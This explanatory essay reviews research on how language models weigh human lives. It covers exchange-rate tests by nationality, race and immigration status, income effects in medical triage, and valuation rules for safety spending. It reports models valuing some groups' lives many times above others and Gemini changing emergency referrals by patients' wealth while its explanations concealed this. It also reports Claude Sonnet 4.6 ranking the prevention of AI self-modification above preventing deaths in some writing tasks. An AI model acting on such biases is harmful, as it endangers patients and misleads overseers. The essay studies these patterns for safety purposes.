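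### Race and immigration status in newer models

By late 2025 GPT-4o was well behind the best models, so Arctotherium ran the exchange-rate test on newer ones and added new categories. The results that October covered race, sex and immigration status, among others. Most models valued white people, men and officers of the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, less than other groups. Some of the rates were extreme:

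| Model | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 Black person = 8 white people |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 undocumented immigrant = more than 40 native-born Americans |
| GPT-5 | 1 person of any other race = about 20 white people |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1 native-born American = 4.3 skilled immigrants |
| Grok 4 Fast | Roughly equal across race and sex |

On race, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave nearly the same results as GPT-5, so the developer's country doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only model close to equality on both race and sex. The test can't show whether xAI trained it for this, but the result suggests that training on human text doesn't inevitably produce large gaps between groups. In November, Arctotherium extended the test to political affiliation and found that models discriminate on that too.

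The results for immigrants depend heavily on wording, which is a strong reason for caution. With Claude Haiku 4.5, "undocumented immigrants" ranked above every other category and "illegal aliens" ranked below every category except ICE agents, although the two terms describe much the same people. With GPT-5, one legal immigrant was worth about 33 ICE agents, one undocumented immigrant was worth roughly the same, and one "illegal alien" was worth about three. Changing only the name from "undocumented immigrant" to "illegal alien" therefore reduced a person's value by a factor of about eleven.

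One explanation is that models respond to the tone of a phrase, learned from the texts that use it, rather than to the people it describes. The model may also infer the questioner's politics from the phrase and answer to suit. On either account, GPT-5 does not have a single exchange rate for these immigrants. The bias could still cause harm, because real documents use these words. If a hospital system used such a model to prioritize patients from staff notes, changing a label in the notes could change a patient's priority.

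### News or a decision

In the most detailed criticism, one critic argued that because the prompt describes the options as observations about the world, a model may take them as two pieces of news and pick the one it would rather hear. A report that an American has recovered from malaria also suggests that Americans are catching malaria, so someone could prefer to hear about a Nigerian's recovery without valuing Nigerians more.

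The critic reran the test with the researchers' code, then rewrote each option to state who would die as well as who would be saved. The gaps between groups shrank:

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Both outcomes stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives equal to one Nigerian life | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

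The order of the groups stayed the same. At a rate of 6.2, a planner would let six Americans die to save one Japanese person. At 1.7, it would wrongly save the smaller group only when the two groups were fairly close in size, for instance two Japanese people instead of three Americans.

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's lead author, replied that the researchers had meant the options as news, which the model would judge against the state of the world it assumed. People everywhere die of terminal illnesses, so news of such cases reveals little about a country. Adding the words "who would otherwise die" had also made little difference to the size of the rates. The later conference version of *Utility Engineering* does list the missing baseline as a limitation, because each model can assume a different one.

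Mazeika's reply weakens the malaria objection but doesn't explain why the rewritten question gives such different rates. The rewritten version is more relevant to safety tradeoffs, because when a triage assistant gives one patient the last bed, it is clear that another patient will go without it.

Other critics object to forcing an answer. A person who found both options offensive might pick one at random, and the choice wouldn't reflect their values. The researchers answer that random or habitual answers cancel out when they average over both orders. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever came first, but it always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. The model therefore seems to pick the first option when it is close to indifferent. A model that objected to ranking nationalities might also pick the first option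 each time, but its answers would average out to equality, so forcing a choice doesn't by itself explain a tenfold gap.

The gap's implications for the model's behavior are harder to determine. "GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life" could mean that it would recommend that trade in a war, count a Japanese life ten times as much when comparing charities, or accept ten times as many workplace deaths at an American factory as at a Japanese one. The test covers none of these situations. Mazeika compared the result to hearing someone say that they hate the people of some country, which is worrying even without evidence that they would act on it. That is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't justify using the tenfold figure to predict what the model would do.

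### Reasoning before the answer

Mazeika also said that forthcoming results would show the exchange rates moving much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer, and compared this to the difference between a person's snap judgments and considered ones. The conference version, published later in 2025, contains no such result.

"Closer to 1" could still leave a sizeable gap, although some readers took the remark to mean that the bias disappears in reasoning models. The effect of reasoning deserves a proper test, because a system that decides whom to protect will often reason first. But a hospital might prefer a faster model for emergency care, and would then get answers made without reasoning. Reasoning could also help a model recognise a test of bias and adjust its answers, without changing how it treats people in ordinary work.

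### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's exchange rates stay the same from one task to another. They gave five models the same choices in a neutral prompt and in four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. Each model could reason at some length before choosing between two outcomes. The 50 outcomes included averting a death in each of seven world regions, sums of money, saving animals and events that affect AI systems. Each model made 122,500 choices.

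Across tasks, models preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it, and the average correlation between two tasks' rankings was 0.96. Their rankings of outcomes about human life were less consistent. For the two tasks that differed most, the correlation between these rankings averaged 0.71 across the five models and fell to 0.42 for Alibaba's Qwen.

Exchange rates varied more between tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate in one task was 2.47 times the rate in another, averaged over the five models. This ratio was 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the more capable model was less consistent. The rate between money and a human life varied 1.89-fold. A regulator would have to justify a change that large in its value of a statistical life (VSL) if only the type of document had changed.

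These figures are not directly comparable with the ten-to-one result. Trhlik and colleagues divide one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set at zero, while *Utility Engineering* counts how many lives give equal utility. Their median also covers pairs of every kind, such as elephants against dollars, not just lives in different regions. The median shows how unstable these trades are in general, but not how much the rate between Nigerian and American lives would change.

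When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three settings. A developer who tested only the neutral prompt would have missed this safety-relevant result.

Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants to read, though the result is the same for the person whose life is at stake. They also tested only writing tasks, so developers of triage, insurance or road safety systems would have to repeat the test in their own settings.

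### From preferences to conduct

A model could rank nationalities in a questionnaire but never act on that ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect how well they work. They first asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between saving different numbers of lives, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species, and to choose between government policies. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted about 94% of new ones.

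Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three language models judged each pair of texts without being told which version had produced which text.

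Promising a higher-ranked outcome did not clearly improve the writing. Judges preferred the text written for that outcome 51.2% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%. The models could do better, since judges preferred their text 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make a strong effort. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse than promising nothing, and the text written for the harmful cause won 40.5% of comparisons.

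This is good evidence that the models don't work harder to save the nationalities they favour. It is less informative about safety tradeoffs, where the danger is that a model would choose the wrong patient. A triage assistant has to choose between people, and in that respect its task is closer to the forced-choice test than to the writing competition. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier work in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations. Giving such advice is much closer to deciding whom to protect than writing an essay is.

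### Asking a model for a price

A designer might ask a model directly how much a person would pay for something, instead of inferring the value from many choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether such answers agree with each other. They gave six models a description of someone's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. In one, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In the other, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another.

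Suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another. If both cost $300, the person should prefer the second flight until its price rises by $100. If the model puts that increase at $40 instead, it has given two incompatible values for the same difference. Ford and colleagues asked each question repeatedly to average out chance variation and still found large inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question, so no single set of dollar values could reproduce the answers.

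The study doesn't cover risks to life, and it measures a model's judgment of somebody else's preferences. But there is little reason to expect models to be more consistent about deaths than about hotel rooms, which have market prices. The study's result is also compatible with the coherent rankings in *Utility Engineering*, because a model can consistently prefer the second flight to the first and still give contradictory answers about how much better it is. Anyone who asks a model for a VSL should at least ask in several ways before using the answer in a safety system.

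### ChatGPT's preference for rich places

Other research finds a bias in favour of rich countries. *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, 2026) describes an analysis of 20.3 million ChatGPT queries about which of two places has smarter, happier or more beautiful people, or is safer. ChatGPT tended to pick the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia. When the question was where people are smarter, nearly all low-income countries ranked near the bottom. The rankings of neighbourhoods within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro closely followed existing social and racial divisions.

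The researchers call this the "silicon gaze" and trace it to training data, in which rich, English-speaking places appear more often and in more detail. They think the bias is built into generative AI and doubt developers can simply correct it.

The audit used GPT-4o-mini, and Trhlik and colleagues report that its answers on this test differed from GPT-4o's by less than 3%. So both models rate people in poor countries as less smart, while GPT-4o puts a higher value on saving their lives. These results are compatible. A model can describe where people are smarter by repeating associations in its training data. When it decides who should receive help, it may draw on what people write about charity and fairness, or reflect the effects of training against discrimination. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

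The bias also depends on the model and the task. When Trhlik and colleagues asked which of 15 countries had better vibes, cooler people or a more interesting culture, models from Mistral, Alibaba and Anthropic leaned towards poorer regions. All five models shifted towards poorer regions when writing a vlog script and towards richer regions in the neutral prompt. An audit that uses only a neutral prompt will therefore tend to overstate a model's average bias towards rich countries across tasks.

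The Center for AI Safety, which led *Utility Engineering*, uses different questions in its 2026 website, the *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*. The site ranks countries by models' answers to two questions: which country's growing influence they would welcome more, and which country they trust more as a force for good. It shows results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each model compares every pair of countries in both orders. The researchers switch off its longer reasoning, but it gives a brief reason with each choice.

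The dashboard's data files have "exchange_rates" in their names, which could mislead people, because the files contain scores like chess ratings. A 400-point lead means the model would pick the higher-scoring country ten times out of eleven, not that it treats one of that country's citizens as worth ten of the other's. A model might rank a country low because of its government and still give its citizens' lives as much weight as anyone's.

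| Source | What the model compares | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| *Utility Engineering* | Saving people from different countries | GPT-4o favours poorer countries |
| Arctotherium | Saving people of different races and immigration status | Most models value white people less |
| Kerche and Graham | Which place has smarter or happier people | ChatGPT favours richer places |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Countries' appeal, and averting deaths by region | Depends on the model and the task |
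| Center for AI Safety | Which country to trust or give more influence | Doesn't measure the value of lives |

None of these tests specifies an individual's income. A country's name is associated with income, but also with race, religion, history and politics, so the inverted order of countries doesn't show that GPT-4o would favour the poorer of two patients in the same ward.

### Training a model to value lives equally

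*Utility Engineering* proposes to correct a model's preferences by training it on the votes of a citizen assembly, a group of people chosen at random to represent the public. The researchers tested this with a simulated assembly. For each question, a large Llama model played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data, and they trained a smaller Llama model to match the simulated votes. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%.

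A diagram in the paper shows the intended effect, with one American life worth five Norwegian lives before training and one afterwards. The paper reports results on agreement with the assembly and political bias, but no exchange rates between lives after training. An assembly made up only of Americans is also a poor judge of how much foreigners' lives should count. Real members might well vote to put their compatriots first, and a model trained on their votes would learn to do the same.

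A developer could instead train the model directly to treat groups equally, then check the result in the decisions the system will make. Alternatively, the surrounding software could apply a value of life that its designers had written down, and the language model would only estimate risks. But if the model overestimated the danger in poor neighbourhoods, its estimates could still bring the bias back. A delivery planner that valued every life equally might then wrongly rule out sending medicine there as too dangerous.

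## What language models do when told a person's income

Language models tend to recommend emergency care more often when told that a patient is poor, though some also recommend fewer scans. When they answer on behalf of a traveller or a household, they put a lower price on what a poorer person wants. A model can be right to consider income when advising someone about their own money, but wrong to do so when dividing protection between people. An older medical algorithm shows how much damage the wrong use can do, even if its designers never meant to rank anyone by money.

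### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so software helps choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. The industry applies tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the coming year, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. Patients scoring in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

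The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while white patients had 3.8.

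Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poverty can still keep insured people from getting care if they lack transport, childcare or time off work. They also mention discrimination and distrust of doctors. The study measured race, not income, but a poor white patient who couldn't get to a clinic would also have had a misleadingly low score. Willingness to pay understates poor people's needs in the same way.

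Changing what the software predicted made a large difference to how many Black patients it ranked as highest risk. The researchers trained new versions on the same data, one to predict costs and another to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the cost version and 26.7% in the illness version. The illness version was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost version. That matters to a health system that wants to save money, but the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex needs.

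In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses, 29.2%. A hospital that relies on its staff to correct a biased score should expect a similarly modest correction.

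### Emergency cases with a label attached

A few words in a patient's notes can be enough for a language model to treat rich and poor patients differently, even without spending data. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had a plain version and 23 others that added a label for income, housing, race, gender or sexual orientation. The models decided how urgent the case was, what tests to run, whether to admit the patient and whether to assess their mental health.

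The models recommended advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and less often for low-income patients. They recommended urgent care and hospital admission more often for unhoused patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that a larger version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, used 1,000 cases with 32 variations each and collected over 1.7 million outputs. It also found that models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

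Income had a statistically clear but mostly small effect on testing. In the 2024 version, a high-income label raised the testing score by 7.4% in Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B and by 3.5% in a smaller Qwen model. Five of the nine models showed no significant difference in testing for any group.

Some other labels had much larger effects, especially on recommendations for mental health assessments. One case described a 40-year-old with vomiting and diarrhoea who appeared weak. At least five models recommended no mental health assessment when the case had no label, but recommended one when the patient was described as unemployed or unhoused. Two doctors who reviewed such cases found no medical reason for the difference. The extra assessment doesn't necessarily help the patient, since it can distract staff from the physical illness.

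Newer models have not clearly improved. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 and found at least as much variation as in GPT-4o. Several marginalised groups again got higher urgency ratings and less advanced testing.

The direction of the effect can also change with the patient's complaint. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a low-income label raised recommendations for brain imaging by 4.0 percentage points. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by making a model recommend more scans for poor patients whatever their complaint.

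Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, found a more worrying pattern in three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They gave the models 19 cases and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. The models referred low-income and uninsured patients to other hospitals more often, which may amount to turning them away. In five of the 19 cases, changing only the income also altered how highly the models ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred, but the changes didn't consistently favor the rich.

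### One headache and twelve ZIP codes

A smaller study isolates the effect of wealth more precisely. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same account of a two-week headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can be a sign of dangerous pressure inside the skull and need urgent examination. Only one sentence about the patient changed between tests, and it either described their insurance, work or housing or gave only a US ZIP code.

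| Model | Lowest emergency referral rate | Highest emergency referral rate | Extra referrals from poorer ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (lives in one of the city's nicest areas) | 73% (uninsured, or in public housing) | 11.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 2.0 points |

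Describing the patient differently changed the referral rate by 13 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini and Claude referred the best-off patients least often. GPT's 13-point difference was between two uninsured patients, so it is weak evidence about how GPT treats rich and poor patients. Each rate is based on only 30 answers.

Wong compared six pairs of ZIP codes, such as New York's Upper East Side, where the median household income is $158,677, and part of the South Bronx, where it is $24,086. Gemini sent 75.1% of patients from the poorer areas to an emergency department and 63.7% of those from the richer areas, and the poorer area had the higher rate in all six pairs. GPT's small difference appeared in only two pairs. Wong did not control for racial make-up or population density, which also differ between ZIP codes, so income may not be the whole cause.

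Gemini's explanations gave no sign of this. In 2,100 answers to prompts with a ZIP code, it never mentioned income, cost or location, and it listed the same warning signs for everyone. When prompts stated the patient's circumstances, the referral rate ranged from 23% to 73%, but the average severity rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10. A hospital that checked only the model's reasoning would miss the difference.

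Asking a model directly might reveal more about what influenced its recommendations. Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 mental health recommendations that it had made only when a patient had a social label. It acknowledged the label's influence in 30 cases and withdrew 24 of the 40 recommendations. But a model may also give such answers because the question implies that it made a mistake.

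Wong suspects that the models assume poor patients can't get a follow-up appointment. American emergency departments must treat people whether or not they can pay, so sending such a patient there could be sensible. This doesn't justify failing to refer richer patients, because all of the patients need urgent examination. At Gemini's rates, 363 of every 1,000 patients from the richer areas would not get an emergency referral, compared with 249 from the poorer ones. With less serious symptoms, the same tendency could leave poor patients with bills for visits they didn't need.

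Prompting the models to ignore occupation, insurance and address, and to judge urgency by the worst plausible cause, helped, but not reliably. Gemini's ZIP code gap fell from 11.4 to 5.8 points, although it widened in the San Francisco Bay Area. The spread across stated descriptions fell from 50 to 17 points for Gemini and from 37 to zero for Claude. Telling a model to consider the worst cause could close the gap simply by raising everyone's referral rate, so the result doesn't prove that the models stopped using wealth.

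The study covers a single set of symptoms. Wong also tried a case of abdominal illness, but the models sent every patient to the emergency department, whatever their income. Income may therefore matter most in borderline cases, where more than one recommendation would be reasonable.

### Two patients and one kidney

These tests present one patient at a time, so they don't show whom a model would choose if it could treat only one. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models to allocate a kidney between a patient who had done nothing to damage their health and one who had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. The models could choose either patient or leave the decision to chance.

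Models and people agreed almost exactly on how responsible the second patient was for the harmful behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Most people gave the kidney to the less culpable patient, but the models usually left the choice to chance and considered it unfair to decide by behaviour. Letting the models reason for longer did not bring their allocations closer to people's.

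The cases don't mention income, but they suggest a better way to test for bias, which is to give the model the option of drawing lots. The nationality exchange rates come from questions that allowed only two answers. A model that ranks groups when it has to pick one might draw lots if it could. A test with one rich and one poor patient could check this.

The result is also a warning against training models to copy human allocations. In many countries smoking is more common among poor people, so a rule that penalises smokers would favour richer patients even without considering income. Drawing lots avoids this, but it can waste a kidney if one patient is much more likely to survive with it.

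### Imitating what a person would pay

In another group of studies, models stand in for a person and state what that person would choose. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, told GPT-4o to imagine being a driver with a given wage, age, sex and education. It then ranked 13 routes that differed in price, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. From the rankings, the researchers calculated how much the imaginary driver would pay to save an hour:

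value of an hour = weight on an hour of travel ÷ weight on a dollar of cost

The value of time rose from $6.74 for a driver who earned $15 an hour to $8.77 for one who earned $50. A 10% higher wage raised it by less than 3%, a weaker response than researchers find in real drivers.

The tolls offered affected the answers far more than the wage did. According to the study's regressions, for a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is on a business trip, GPT-4o valued an hour of her time at about $8 when the tolls were lowest and about $43 when they were highest. Real drivers' answers also depend on the prices they see, but an assistant that used such a figure to choose routes would be relying heavily on how someone had framed the question.

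The newest models can respond too strongly to income. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) had six models advise a family of four on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and lakes at the price of a yearly tax. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000, and the household's income was $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. In all 69 comparisons the researchers could score, the tax a model would accept stayed the same or rose with income.

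Two of the older models gave unusable advice. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, told the family on $75,000 to vote yes every time, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra responded sensibly to the size of the tax, but they would accept taxes about four and six times as high as people do. These two models had income elasticities between 1.0 and 2.2, while surveys of people usually find values well below 1. With an elasticity of 2.2, the family on $75,000 would pay over five times as much as the family on $35,000.

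In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a tradeoff closer to safety. They wrote short accounts of whole lives, varying the household's income, the age at death and other details. About 2,900 Americans and GPT-5.4 then chose which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person more often, about 66% of the time, partly because its answers were less erratic.

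GPT-5.4 was less reliable at estimating how much people value a longer life. When it answered at once, it valued longevity relative to income about 45% more than people did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it valued longevity about 127% more, even though reasoning made it better at predicting which life people would choose.

The prompts didn't include the chooser's own income, so the study measures a typical American's tradeoff rather than how that tradeoff changes with wealth. Adding a person's age, sex, family situation and attitudes to money and risk did not noticeably improve the results. A model that accurately predicts Americans' average preferences may still give an individual poor advice.

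### Advising and allocating

Suppose a safer heater costs $600 and cuts its owner's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. One person has a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5 million, and another has a VSL of $20 million because they earn four times as much. The heater is worth $500 to the poorer person and $2,000 to the richer one, so a good adviser would tell only the richer person to buy it. An adviser that used a VSL of $10 million for both would tell the poorer person to buy it too, even though it costs more than it is worth to them. A uniform safety rule can cause the same overpayment.

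Now suppose a city has one heater to give away. The poorer person's old heater is more dangerous, so a new one would cut their risk of death by 2 in 10,000, while the richer person's risk would still fall by 1 in 10,000. The poorer person would now pay $1,000 for the heater and the richer person $2,000, so software that gives it to whoever would pay more would choose the richer person. Over 10,000 such pairs, that rule would prevent one death, while giving the heater to the person in more danger would prevent two.

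Both decisions use the same two people and the same VSLs. When the model advises, the person who follows the advice pays for the safety and gets it, so their willingness to pay shows what they would have to give up. When the city gives the heater away, neither person pays. The richer person's higher VSL then mostly reflects having more money, and using it to decide who gets the heater favors them for their wealth even though the heater isn't for sale. The richer person could also buy a heater themselves.

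Income can still be relevant to allocation as evidence of risk. A patient with no heating at home may be more likely to die after leaving hospital, which is a good reason to keep them there longer. This changes the estimate of the risk but not the value of averting it. It also requires facts about the patient, because a hospital can't tell from a ZIP code whether somebody has heating or a family doctor.

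The same separation would improve medical advice. A patient's income doesn't change how dangerous a headache is, so the model should give everyone with the same symptoms the same severity rating. The recommendation can depend on money, because an uninsured patient may need to know that the emergency department has to see them and how to get help with the bill. Gemini gave rich and poor patients the same severity rating but changed the recommendation without telling them why, so a patient couldn't correct a wrong assumption.

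An assistant also shouldn't rely on its own idea of what poor people want. GPT-4o gave income too little weight and the newest models gave it too much, so a user would do better if the assistant explained the risk and the price and asked about their budget. People may give a low figure without knowing the risk. For example, someone may turn down a heater because nobody has told them that their old one is dangerous.

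Some decisions that look like advice to one person put others at risk, such as when a driverless car uses the value of its passenger's time to choose its speed. In the earlier example of the parked cars, if the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the car slows down because the delay costs 2.8 cents and the pedestrian's safety is worth 16 cents. At $200 an hour, the delay costs about 28 cents, so the car keeps its speed. The passenger's income decides how much protection the pedestrian gets, even though the pedestrian's life has the same value in both cases. Using one value of time for all passengers would prevent this.

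A model's advice to individuals can also affect how public resources are allocated if someone adds it up. A family that asks how to vote on a water tax wants an answer that fits its budget. But if an agency used the same model's figures to decide which river to clean first, a household earning $75,000 could count five times as much as one earning $35,000.

A hospital's AI assistant may both advise patients and help rank them for care. If a patient writes that they can't afford an ambulance, that information is useful for advising them but should not affect their place in the queue. The safest design keeps such messages away from the software that ranks patients. Leaving out income is not enough, because a ZIP code or a record of past spending can indicate it. The hospital would still have to run the same cases with different addresses and insurance, and compare who gets the bed.

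## One safety decision under each valuation rule

Suppose an AI system manages a national fund for repairing old gas pipes and has to choose between two districts of 10,000 people each. A repair in district A, where everyone earns $40,000, would avert three expected deaths. A repair in district B, where everyone earns $160,000, would avert two. The methods that regulators, courts and insurers use to value deaths lead to different choices here, and the best choice also depends on who pays for the repair.

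### The choice under each rule

Each repair costs $18 million, and the only qualified crew has time for one. National taxpayers, who earn $80,000 on average, pay for it. The value of a statistical life (VSL) at that income is $10 million. All the deaths would happen within a year, so they need no discounting. A repair removes the whole risk of death, which is 3 in 10,000 for each resident of A and 2 in 10,000 for each resident of B. The pipes cause no nonfatal injuries and endanger nobody outside the two districts.

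For the damages and premium rules, the system works for the company that owns the pipes, which pays for the repair and counts only the money it would save. The company always has to compensate each victim's family. Each victim would have worked for another 30 years and spent three-quarters of their income on the family. Courts discount at 1.5% and add $500,000 for lost companionship, and the insurer adds 30% to expected payouts.

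| Rule | Repair in A | Repair in B | Choice | Deaths averted that would reverse it | Difference in cost that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count of lives | 3 deaths | 2 deaths | A | More than 3 in B | None |
| Uniform VSL | $30 million | $20 million | A | More than 3 in B | B over $10 million cheaper |
| Income-scaled VSL, elasticity 1 | $15 million | $40 million | B | More than 8 in A | A over $25 million cheaper |
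| Income-scaled VSL, elasticity 0.6 | $19.8 million | $30.3 million | B | More than 4.6 in A | A over $10.5 million cheaper |
| Distributional weights, both elasticities 1 | $30 million | $20 million | A | More than 3 in B | B over $10 million cheaper |
| Lost-earnings damages | $3.7 million | $6.8 million | B | More than 5.5 in A | A over $3.1 million cheaper |
| Insurance premiums | $4.8 million | $8.8 million | B | More than 5.5 in A | A over $4 million cheaper |

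The last two columns change one number at a time and assume that the system has to choose one of the repairs.

At an elasticity of 1, the VSL is $5 million in A and $20 million in B. At 0.6, it is about $6.6 million and $15.2 million. The damages start from a family's annual loss, which is $30,000 in A and $120,000 in B, or about $720,000 and $2.88 million over 30 years. With the companionship award added, a death costs the company $1.22 million in A and $3.38 million in B.

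### What would reverse each choice

The plain count and the uniform VSL lead to the same choice only because the two repairs cost the same. If the repair in B cost $1 million, the plain count would still lead to A, at an extra $17 million to avert one more death. The uniform VSL would lead to B, because the benefit there would exceed the cost by $19 million, compared with $12 million in A. The plain count also sets no limit on spending, so it would justify even a $500 million repair in A. Under the uniform VSL, the limit for that repair would be $30 million.

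With an elasticity of 1, the system would choose B even if the repair in A were free, because A's net benefit would then be $15 million and B's would be $22 million.

A single condition covers the uniform, income-scaled and weighted rules. As before, ε is the income elasticity of the VSL and η is the rate at which a dollar loses value as income rises. When the costs are equal, the system chooses A if

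3 × 40,000^(ε − η) > 2 × 160,000^(ε − η)

which is true when ε − η is below about 0.29. A uniform VSL sets both to zero. Without weights, η is zero and only a very low elasticity leads to A. Of the three elasticities that the EPA's analysts use, 0.08 gives A, while 0.40 and 1.0 give B.

If ε is 1, weights lead to A only when η is above about 0.71. The White House's former value of 1.4 is above that, as are all the estimates the British Treasury cites, which run from 1.0 to 1.5. The square-root utility in the earlier examples has an η of only 0.5. With that utility, a system that added up everyone's utility equally would repair the pipes in B and let one more person die.

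A company that counted only damages would make neither repair, because the two together would save it just $10.4 million. If a regulator ordered it to make one, it would choose B. It would switch to A if courts awarded more than $3.6 million for lost companionship, or if all the victims in B were retired and their families lost no earnings. In the second case, expected damages in B would fall to $1 million, although the explosions would kill just as many people. It would also choose A if its insurer charged the same premium per expected death in both districts. It would then save $8.1 million by repairing A and $5.4 million by repairing B, but neither saving would cover the cost of the repair.

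### When each district pays for itself

Now suppose there are two crews and no national fund. Each district can pay $1,800 per resident for its own repair or keep the money. The table shows what the repair is worth to one resident under each VSL.

| | Cost | Own VSL, elasticity 1 | Own VSL, elasticity 0.6 | Uniform VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | $1,800 | $1,500 | $1,979 | $3,000 |
| District B | $1,800 | $4,000 | $3,031 | $2,000 |

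At an elasticity of 1, people in A would rather keep their $1,800. A system that used the uniform VSL would make them buy the repair and leave each of them $300 worse off by their own valuation. The income-scaled figure is defensible here because it reflects what the people at risk would pay to reduce that risk, they keep whatever they don't spend, and their decision takes nothing from anyone in B.

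This result depends on the elasticity, though. People in A would buy the repair at any elasticity below about 0.74, and estimates fall on both sides of that figure. A system should therefore ask the residents, if it can, whether they would buy it.

A district's average can also hide disagreement among residents about whether the repair is worth the charge. If two-thirds of the people in A earned $20,000 and the rest earned $80,000, then at an elasticity of 1 the repair would be worth $750 to each lower earner and $3,000 to each higher earner. A flat charge of $1,400 per person would be less than the average value of $1,500 but would leave two-thirds of the residents worse off. A charge of 3.5% of income would raise the same sum and leave everyone better off.

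The income-scaled choice can be defended even when the national fund pays and has only one crew, if B compensates A. People in A value their repair at $1,500 each, and people in B value theirs at $4,000. If each resident of B paid a resident of A $2,500 to let the crew go to B, both would prefer that to a repair in A. Economists usually justify adding up willingness to pay in this way, by arguing that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Without the payment, people in A face a risk of 3 in 10,000 with no compensation.

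People in A might feel entitled to the repair and ask for more than $4,000 each to give it up, which B would not pay. A repair fund usually has no power to arrange such a deal, so its software shouldn't choose as if one had happened.

### One model for many decisions

An official who wrongly chose B would avert one fewer death in expectation. If a thousand cities gave the same kind of choice to a model that scaled the value of lives to income, its choices would avert 2,000 deaths instead of 3,000. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the values it wants its Claude models to have, suggests that a model imagine a thousand people sending the same message, because its responses work more like policies than individual choices. It also warns that errors may repeat across conversations.

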